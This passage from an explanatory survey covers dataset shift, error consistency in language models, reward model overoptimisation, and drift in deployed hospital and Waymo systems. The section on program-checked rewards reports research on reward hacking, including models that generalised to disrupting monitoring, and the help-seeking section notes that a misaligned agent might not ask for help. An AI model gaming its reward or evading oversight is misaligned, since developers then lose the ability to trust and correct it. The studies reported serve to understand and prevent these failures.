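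Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and gave them more weight in a second round of training. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels instead raised it to 85.8%, so the method achieved most of that gain with the same pictures.

Such corrections need enough exceptions to learn from. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each rare group had only two validation examples. A developer who tried many settings could easily find a model that classified both correctly by luck. Validation scores were consistently higher than test scores, and choosing settings by validation score sometimes led to the wrong ones.

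Variety in the training data helps here as well, but it can also reduce accuracy on some questions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models on questions that contained false cues, then tested them on kinds of cue that were not in the training set. Accuracy on these new kinds rose with the number of different kinds in the training set, but accuracy fell on ordinary questions, where a cue such as the usual background points to the right answer.

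### How much of a model's error repeats

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this randomness to test whether models fail consistently or erratically. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times, then split its error into squared bias and variance, as in the formula for survey estimates, with runs in place of samples.

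Their main measure is the share of the total error that comes from variance. They calculated it in three ways, with similar results. The simplest to follow uses squared errors. Each answer to a multiple-choice question becomes a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If a model sometimes gives the right answer and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the split is as follows:

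| Answers over many runs | Squared bias | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 20% of the time | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |

In the table, the share of the error from variance rises from 20% to 80% because the bias falls while the variance stays the same, so a higher share does not mean that a model is less accurate.

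Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different answers to the same question. The longer answers were still less consistent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. However, allowing more reasoning slightly reduced variance's share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. The longer, less consistent answers may therefore come from runs in which the model was already having trouble.

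To study scale, Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent, because bias fell faster than variance. They describe this last trend as noisy, and part of it may reflect the pattern in the table, with larger models moving from nearly always wrong to sometimes right.

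Hägele and colleagues found a similar result when they trained small transformers to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. They learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably over many steps.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is practical for exam questions, but often not for an agent's actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, because the agent often cannot undo them and try again.

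None of this measures the effect of dataset shift. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed while varying its random choices and, on some tasks, the examples in the prompt. Systematic error is the error that stays the same across training samples, which can differ from the error that stays the same across runs of one model. If every retrained version of a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the error looks erratic from one run to the next, but the 40% failure rate is systematic. Conversely, an error that one model makes in every run may disappear after retraining on a different sample.

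Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but rejects this conclusion, arguing that the method depends on questions with known answers and so cannot detect a model that stays consistent and passes its tests while its outputs gradually move away from reality.

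The objection is right about open-ended use and about tests whose answers are out of date. The simulated instrument with a slowly drifting bias had the same problem. But the method also measures bias, though some of Kinne's wording suggests that it measures only consistency. If a model is consistently wrong on a question with a correct answer key, the method detects a large bias. Kinne, who founded a company that offers a way to detect such drift, gives no measurements of how common it is in language models.

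Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear and correct goals, which limits what their results show about systematic error. They expect that if developers train a model towards a goal that differs from what the developers want, the resulting bias will make up a growing share of the error as the model gets better at pursuing that goal.

### Easy questions and repeated failures

The language models in that study date from 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper uses these answers to calculate how often the model would be right on one try, on repeated tries and across a whole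 group.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each averaged 86%. A single mistake in those sixteen answers fails the group, so some drop is inevitable. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of groups would pass. The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes are concentrated in a few questions.

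| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times out of four | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost nothing from extra tries. It failed about 2% of the questions nearly every time and answered almost all the others correctly every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, was much more erratic. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. The difference between the strongest and weakest models fits what Hägele and colleagues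 found on easy questions, where larger models made fewer but more consistent errors. This difference is weaker evidence about scale, because the models differ in much more than size.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, with models misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in perception. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for complete groups rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

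Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one group of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three combined. But a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail its close variants. The failures therefore often depended on a detail of a particular picture or wording, so a test with only one version of each question could easily miss them.

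Some errors clearly reflect what is common in the training data. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with one crucial condition changed. The visual errors are harder to explain because they could come from gaps in the training images or from the way the models encode pictures, and the exam does not separate these causes.

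The scores also overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. On the original questions in the final set, people were right 91% of the time, below the best models' accuracy on a single try. But people and models struggled with different tasks. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

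## Experiments with learned reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often score its outputs with a reward model, which learns from human judgements. If the scores differ from what people want, the developers are training the language model towards the wrong goal.

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

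1. The developer fine-tunes a language model on example answers. The result is the starting model.
2. The starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

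Reward models usually express a preference through the difference between two scores:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

People should choose A 73% of the time if it leads by one point and 88% of the time if it leads by two.

### How optimisation selects errors

The reward model learns from the starting model's answers, but reinforcement learning then changes which answers the language model gives. To limit this shift, developers usually reduce the reward model's score by a penalty for distance from the starting model. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the new model's answers. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score),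 then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose all answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores one in 10,000 of them 10 points too high. Optimisation makes the overrated answers about 22,000 times as common relative to the others, so their share rises from 0.01% to 69%. The average error rises from 0.001 points to 6.9. A test on 1,000 of the starting model's answers would give little warning, because it would have a 90% chance of containing no overrated answers.

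In the proofs about misspecified predictors, shift did the most damage when it made the inputs with the largest errors common. Optimising against a reward model tends to produce this worst case, because it makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not the scores are right, and so selects for errors instead of sampling them at random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, compares this to selective inference, in which researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Reinforcement learning agents overestimate the value of untried actions for a similar reason.

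*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that selection alone doesn't have to make a policy worse, using a reward model whose score is true quality plus independent noise. If both parts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 points above average, with half of that from quality and half from noise. Choosing from more answers would still improve quality, though by less than it raises the score.

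True quality falls only if the scores become less reliable as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

### The 2022 experiments with a gold reward

Measuring this effect with people would have required a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model chose the better answer in each pair, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models.

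The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small reward model's score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. R is zero for the starting model, a measures how quickly true reward rises, and b measures how strongly further optimisation undermines it. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It is back to zero at d = 7.4, where all the training has produced a model no better than the one it started from.

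| Distance d | True reward, b = 0.5 | True reward, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.4 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 12.2 | −3.05 | 0 |

Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so their peaks were higher and came later, as in the right-hand column.

More comparison data also raised the peak gold score and reduced overoptimisation when Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Part of the error was therefore random error in the reward model, which optimisation had turned into a consistent overestimate.

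Two other results were less expected. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The penalty on distance had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result for the penalty may depend on their training settings. The experiment could not detect mistakes in human judgement, because the gold model was right by definition.

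### How far more comparisons go

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did. In their experiments, the highest true reward that optimisation reached with M comparisons was close to

constant + slope × √(ln M)

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers generated 8,192 answers, used the reward model to choose among them, and checked the gold model's score for the chosen answer. The formula also fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a formula with ln M instead of √(ln M) fitted almost equally well.

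The formula has no upper limit, so the remaining error has no strict minimum, but it shrinks extremely slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times as many.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, because the draws are independent, give no information about any others. The best of 2M draws is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, so no method can gain more than roughly that amount. Real reward models can generalise between similar answers, which the simple model rules out, but their results still followed the predicted curve.

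The same analysis suggests limiting optimisation to a KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons raises the limit by only about 0.7.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some inputs will always cause a model to generalise wrongly, even as models and datasets grow, and that nobody can know in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

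The gold-reward experiments count against the strong version of this claim. Gao and colleagues studied best-of-n selection, in which the reward model picks the answer it scores highest out of n. They chose a formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Such a prediction requires measurements of true reward, which the gold model supplied at almost no cost. A developer who has only human judgements can still measure true reward by asking people about the optimised model's answers, but this is harder when people cannot tell which answers are good.

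### Refreshing the reward model

Aouad and colleagues proved their limit for the case where the developer chooses all the pairs before learning anything about their quality. Developers can instead have the current policy write new answers, collect judgements on those and retrain the reward model. This fresh data from use covers the kinds of answer that optimisation has made common.

Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, and a and b stay the same, the rewards add up to

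R = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a policy that reaches d = 7.4 in one round gains nothing, but one that gets there in two rounds of 3.7 gains 1.28 in each. Taken literally, the formula also implies that the highest achievable reward is proportional to the number of rounds, though Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Retraining a reward model on new comparisons seems to reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a gold reward model, collecting comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every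 method they used.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the end, this gave it four times as much data, which may explain part of the improvement. However, a reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first one, so the source of the comparisons mattered too. At large distances, later policies still had positive gold scores, while the first round's policy had fallen below zero.

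The choice of starting policy in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, that policy could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. One reason was that long optimisation had made its answers less varied, and a better reward model can correct a policy only if the policy still sometimes produces better answers.

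*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives a clear example of what refreshing a reward model corrects. The reward model learned to distinguish 4,000 example answers written by GPT-5.1 from the answers of a small language model. It used eight features, including topic, length, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Wiliński and colleagues then trained the small model to score well on the reward model, which they either kept fixed or refitted on recent answers.

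| Measure | Fixed reward model | Refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (examples: 532 tokens) | 1,480 | about 648 |
| Chance that an example outscores the model's answer | 7.6% | about 54% |
| Wins against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Wins when length is not a feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The fixed reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, and the language model's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By then the reward model usually scored them above the real examples it had learned to recognise. Refitting the reward model stopped this growth. Removing length from its features also stopped it, and worked almost as well. However, a developer can only remove a misleading feature after identifying it, and most reward models do not have a short list of named features to inspect. Another language model judged which answers won, so its preferences may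 have affected the results.

Video generation has the same problem. In *CoRe* (2026), training a generator against a fixed reward model raised the reward while image quality declined. *CoRe* attributes this to missing judgements on the kinds of samples that optimisation produces, and addresses it by repeatedly refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

Fresh judgements are more useful if the developer chooses which answers to compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared four ways of collecting judgements for a language model with 9 billion parameters. A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, made the judgements in place of people. The best method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 judgements. It also trained 100 small networks that each estimated the reward separately. For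 each prompt, the policy wrote sixteen answers, and the method requested a judgement on the pair about which the small networks disagreed most.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the result of 200,000 choices between the starting model's answers. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold advantage at a million choices, but that figure comes from extending two fitted curves far beyond the data. They also found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even though their reward models kept receiving new judgements. Adding a small constant to the training signal prevented the collapse.

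According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a policy and reward model that adapt closely to each other can also settle on a shared shortcut if nothing from outside corrects them. This resembles a stable point under performativity, where retraining keeps a model that is wrong for its purpose. New human judgements prevent such shortcuts only to the extent that people can recognise them.

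### When a program checks the answer

For some tasks, developers can avoid using a learned reward. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run computer code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a learned reward model is easier for a policy to exploit. The guide acknowledges that programs mostly cannot check whether an open-ended answer is helpful.

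An exact check avoids the errors of a learned reward, so the reward stays accurate when the policy's answers shift. But many checks are only approximately right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checking program tests only whether the response labels those examples correctly, so a response can pass without stating a general rule. As the model gives more such responses, its reward can rise while its correctness falls. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward at the expense of the real objective. In the paper's language-model experiment, a correction to training reversed the decline in correctness.

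*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on an exact reward with training on seven flawed checkers, each with a fault at a different stage of the reward calculation. Training on one overly generous checker lowered the true reward in every repeated run, significantly in most, and training on a second checker lowered it more.

More training examples would not fix a checker like this, because it makes the same mistake every time. Its error is more clearly systematic than that of a learned reward model, which improves with more comparisons, but it can also be easier to remove. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing checkers on many unusual inputs before training and comparing lenient and strict versions. In its experiments on mathematics, code and structured commands, search and simple reinforcement learning both exploited realistic bugs to produce answers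 with high reward and low correctness.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where a model learned it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained language models in an environment they could exploit, then tested them for other kinds of misbehaviour. Models that had learned to hack the reward behaved worse in these tests. This result independently confirmed earlier findings. Each result is an average over four or five training runs.

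Closing the loopholes in the environment reduced the misbehaviour, as did inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompt that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this setting. The experimenters also tried to give models a similar belief in advance by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. The models appeared to have adopted the belief when questioned, but reward hacking still made them behave worse elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the documents alone had already increased misbehaviour, mainly in a test of whether models would disrupt monitoring. Tests in which a model seems to hold a belief in one setting may therefore be of little use for predicting how later training will generalise.

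### Detecting shift and asking for help

All these remedies improve the reward before or during training. Plaut argues that broader training cannot prevent every shift, so developers should also train agents to notice shift. An agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help or take a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing.

People could instead supervise agents constantly, but there will soon be too many agents to watch, and people may react too slowly to stop a harmful action. A second AI system could watch the agents, but it can also make errors under dataset shift. Plaut's approach needs human attention only when an agent asks for it.

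Asking for help depends on the agent recognising when it needs it. Plaut and collaborators tested this in CoinRun, the game in which agents run to the end of the level and ignore a coin that has moved. When an agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking on randomly chosen levels, perhaps because moving a small coin changes the image so little.

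Two simple rules did best. One had the agent ask for help whenever its most likely action had a low probability, and the other had it ask with a fixed probability at every step. At 1% per step, for example, an agent has a 63% chance of asking within 100 steps, so help usually arrives on levels that take too long. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the request could come too late.

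Language models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and collaborators tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that answers a model gave a higher probability were more likely to be correct, and that this relation was stronger in more capable models. In models fine-tuned for chat, however, the probabilities were unreliable, so answers given a probability of 90% were not necessarily right 90% of the time.

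In another experiment, researchers told language-model agents to quit a task if they could not rule out harmful consequences or needed more information to act safely. Twelve models attempted 144 simulated tasks involving tools. On a scale from 0 to 3, the instruction raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. The researchers did not compare the instruction with a general one to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain the whole improvement.

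Asking for help also has a mathematical justification. Suppose an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. Trial and error cannot guarantee a good result, because the first mistake is permanent. Plaut and collaborators proved that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor over time while asking for help in an ever smaller share of steps. If requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, for instance, the agent would ask in 1% of 10,000 steps but only 0.1% of a million. The proof assumes that knowledge transfers between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which the CoinRun detectors could not do.

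Without a mentor, the agent can abstain and receive a reward of zero. A second theorem shows that it can still approach the best possible average reward if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent explores near familiar situations first and abstains in very unfamiliar ones, so it misses some opportunities where acting would have gone well, as happens with pessimism in offline reinforcement learning.

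Plaut accepts that asking supervisors may become impractical when each has many agents, and that companies may deploy agents anyway. A misaligned agent might also choose not to ask. Plaut responds that the method should be used in training, where an agent uncertain about its objective has a reason to seek information about it.

This does not cover an agent that has learned to exploit a faulty reward. Plaut excludes failures that already occurred in training, and reward hacking often occurs there. The exploit is familiar to such an agent and has always been rewarded, so nothing prompts the agent to ask for help. The reward model may still be uncertain about the resulting answers, and Asghari and colleagues' method uses that uncertainty to decide when to consult people. The method would miss an error if all 100 networks made it.

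## What happened to deployed systems in hospitals, on roads and in recommendation

Deployed systems make errors that no experimenter planned, and these errors affect patients, passengers and viewers. Researchers seldom know what would have happened without the system. Because several things usually change at once, researchers often have to infer the cause of a failure from its timing.

In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) describe two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose performance changed, with a clear cause in only one case. That model estimates the risk that a patient will consider or attempt suicide within 30 days. In its first year, typically one in 19 of the patients it flagged did so. In February 2021 the figure abruptly fell to one in 136, after the hospital had begun using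 the model on a much broader population. Among the kind of patients it had covered before, the figure was still one in 22. The researchers could still identify this original group, so they could establish that the change of population explained nearly all of the drop.

The other model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. In the last year of the study, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the predictions. Either the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions or the model had become less accurate, and the figures fit both explanations.

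### Retraining a model of hospital admissions

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found a clear benefit from retraining. They replayed records from an emergency department in Perth, Australia. Their model uses what a nurse records when a patient arrives to predict whether the hospital will admit them. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They left one version fixed and retrained two others, one every three months and one every six, on all the records available by then.

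| Average for 2018–2023 | No retraining | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Error in beds needed per day | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual share of patients admitted. Retraining every six months cut the bed error from about 12% to about 6% of the hospital's daily admissions, which averaged about 62 patients. Retraining every three months brought no further improvement.

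The fixed model's AUROC was higher in the later years than in the training period (0.875 against 0.860), even though its bed error rose from almost zero to more than seven. Anyone checking AUROC alone would have missed the problem. As in the vaccination surveys, the order stayed roughly right, but the predicted rates, which a hospital needs to work out how many beds to prepare, were wrong.

The bed error of the retrained models also rose over the six years, so retraining did not remove all of the error. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining used every record since 2016, so only a small part of the data reflected the latest changes. They suggest testing shorter training windows. The fixed model did worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19, but the study cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from other changes at the hospital.

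No one at the hospital acted on the predictions, because this was a replay. The new records showed what happened to patients without the model, so those records were well suited to retraining it.

### Models that prevent the outcome they predict

Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain warning sign die under usual care, compared with 10% of other patients. A hospital installs a model that flags the sign, and clinicians treat the flagged patients early. The death rate among patients with the sign falls to 10%, the same as among other patients. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records without accounting for the early treatment, the model will predict no extra risk for patients with the sign.

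If clinicians then stop treating these patients early, the death rate returns to 40%, and the next retraining restores the warning. The model can alternate between giving and omitting the warning indefinitely, like the forecasts in Perdomo and colleagues' example that switch between 0 and 1. Data from more patients would not help, because the records correctly describe what happened under the care those patients received.

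*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can look inaccurate because clinicians act on its predictions. Its example is a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure up to six hours ahead in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and in many patients the blood pressure never drops. When the hospital compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to exaggerate the risk. More effective treatment makes the model look worse, so the hospital may abandon it even though it is helping patients.

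Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the size of this effect by simulation, using data on 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. After retraining, the mortality model's specificity fell by 9% to 39%, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so the retrained model would have raised many more false alarms.

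Vaid and colleagues also simulated a hospital that installs the kidney model before training a new mortality model, and another that uses both models at once. Preventing kidney injury changes who dies, so one model can distort the data for another. Developers of the mortality model might not know that the kidney model had influenced their records. No single way of updating kept performance steady in all the scenarios. The size of the losses depends on the simulated responses to the predictions, so the study shows how large the effect could be but doesn't measure how often it occurs in real hospitals.

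Hospitals have also faced shifts that their models did not cause. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that sepsis alert patterns changed during the first wave of COVID-19 and that one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off. Retraining on new records would be a natural remedy if the hospital could tell how much its own alerts had affected those records.

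### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction can also cause the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues give the hypothetical example of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital withholds it from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They no longer receive ECMO, and more of them die. A model retrained on these deaths predicts a survival rate of zero. If ECMO improves, the hospital cannot learn this from its records, because none of these patients receives the treatment.

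van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can do this kind of harm while its AUROC stays high or even rises. Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to reduce overtreatment, so it keeps the therapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours generally die sooner, and the model correctly predicts this. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

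The following numbers illustrate the effect, with equally many patients in each group:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival when everyone is treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Six-month survival when only slow-growing tumours are treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. The AUROC rises because the difference in survival between the groups has grown. The model is now badly calibrated for fast-growing tumours, since it predicts 40% survival but only 20% of these patients survive. Retraining would correct the prediction to 20%, and the hospital would go on withholding treatment. The retrained model would then be a stable point, since retraining it again would leave its predictions unchanged.

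The theorem covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same. There, a change in AUROC can reveal harm if the hospital also considers whom it treated before. If it used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUROC means harm. If it used to treat no one and now treats the patients at highest risk, as with the sepsis model, a lower AUROC means the treatment is helping.

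Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. Each group's outcomes are then the same as before, so the new treatment decisions have not changed them. A hospital that requires calibration to stay steady may therefore reject models that save lives.

The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook aggressive treatment. This use does not show that the scores cause harm, because that depends on how much the patients would have gained from the treatment.

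### Breaking the loop

The simplest precaution is to record who received a warning and what treatment followed. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an account of Vaid and colleagues' study from Mount Sinai, the lead researcher's institution, stresses the need to track patients affected by predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues add that hospitals should measure how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it and the model then appears to overestimate risk, the advice may be working.

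Recording treatment is not enough if every flagged patient is treated. In the warning-sign example, the hospital would then learn nothing new about the 40% risk without early treatment. Offline reinforcement learning has the same gap when an action never appears in the records.

The hospital could fill this gap with a held-out group, hiding the warnings for a random 5% of flagged patients and using only their outcomes to estimate the risk under usual care. With 1,000 flagged patients, 50 would go without a warning, and about 20 of them would die, compared with 5 if the warnings were shown. Few hospitals could justify this once they knew that the warnings saved lives. Withholding warnings is easier to defend while their benefit is uncertain, and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. Such trials are expensive and can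 take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

The developer can also use prediction under intervention, in which the model estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Ordinary models predict the outcome under whatever care the hospital happens to give. In the first example, the new model would give a patient with the warning sign a 40% risk of death without early treatment and a 10% risk with it. These risks stay the same when clinicians start treating more patients, so correct retraining would not erase the warning. In the radiotherapy example, the model would show that treatment raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for slow-growing ones.

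Ideally, developers would train such models on data from randomised trials. They can also use ordinary records if clinicians treat only some of the patients. If 80% of the patients with the sign receive early treatment, the developer can count each untreated patient five times so that the untreated group represents all of them. This is another form of importance weighting. It works only if the records contain every reason for treatment that also affects survival. If clinicians skip treatment for patients who look well and don't record that judgement, the estimated risk without treatment will be too low, and more records of the same kind will not correct it.

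### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has a long public record of failures and fixes. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo gives 22 September 2025 as the date of the first known event in which one of its cars slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted.

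In October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought other such incidents had probably already occurred.

Waymo installed a software fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A letter from the Austin school district, published by NHTSA, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because installation continued until 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

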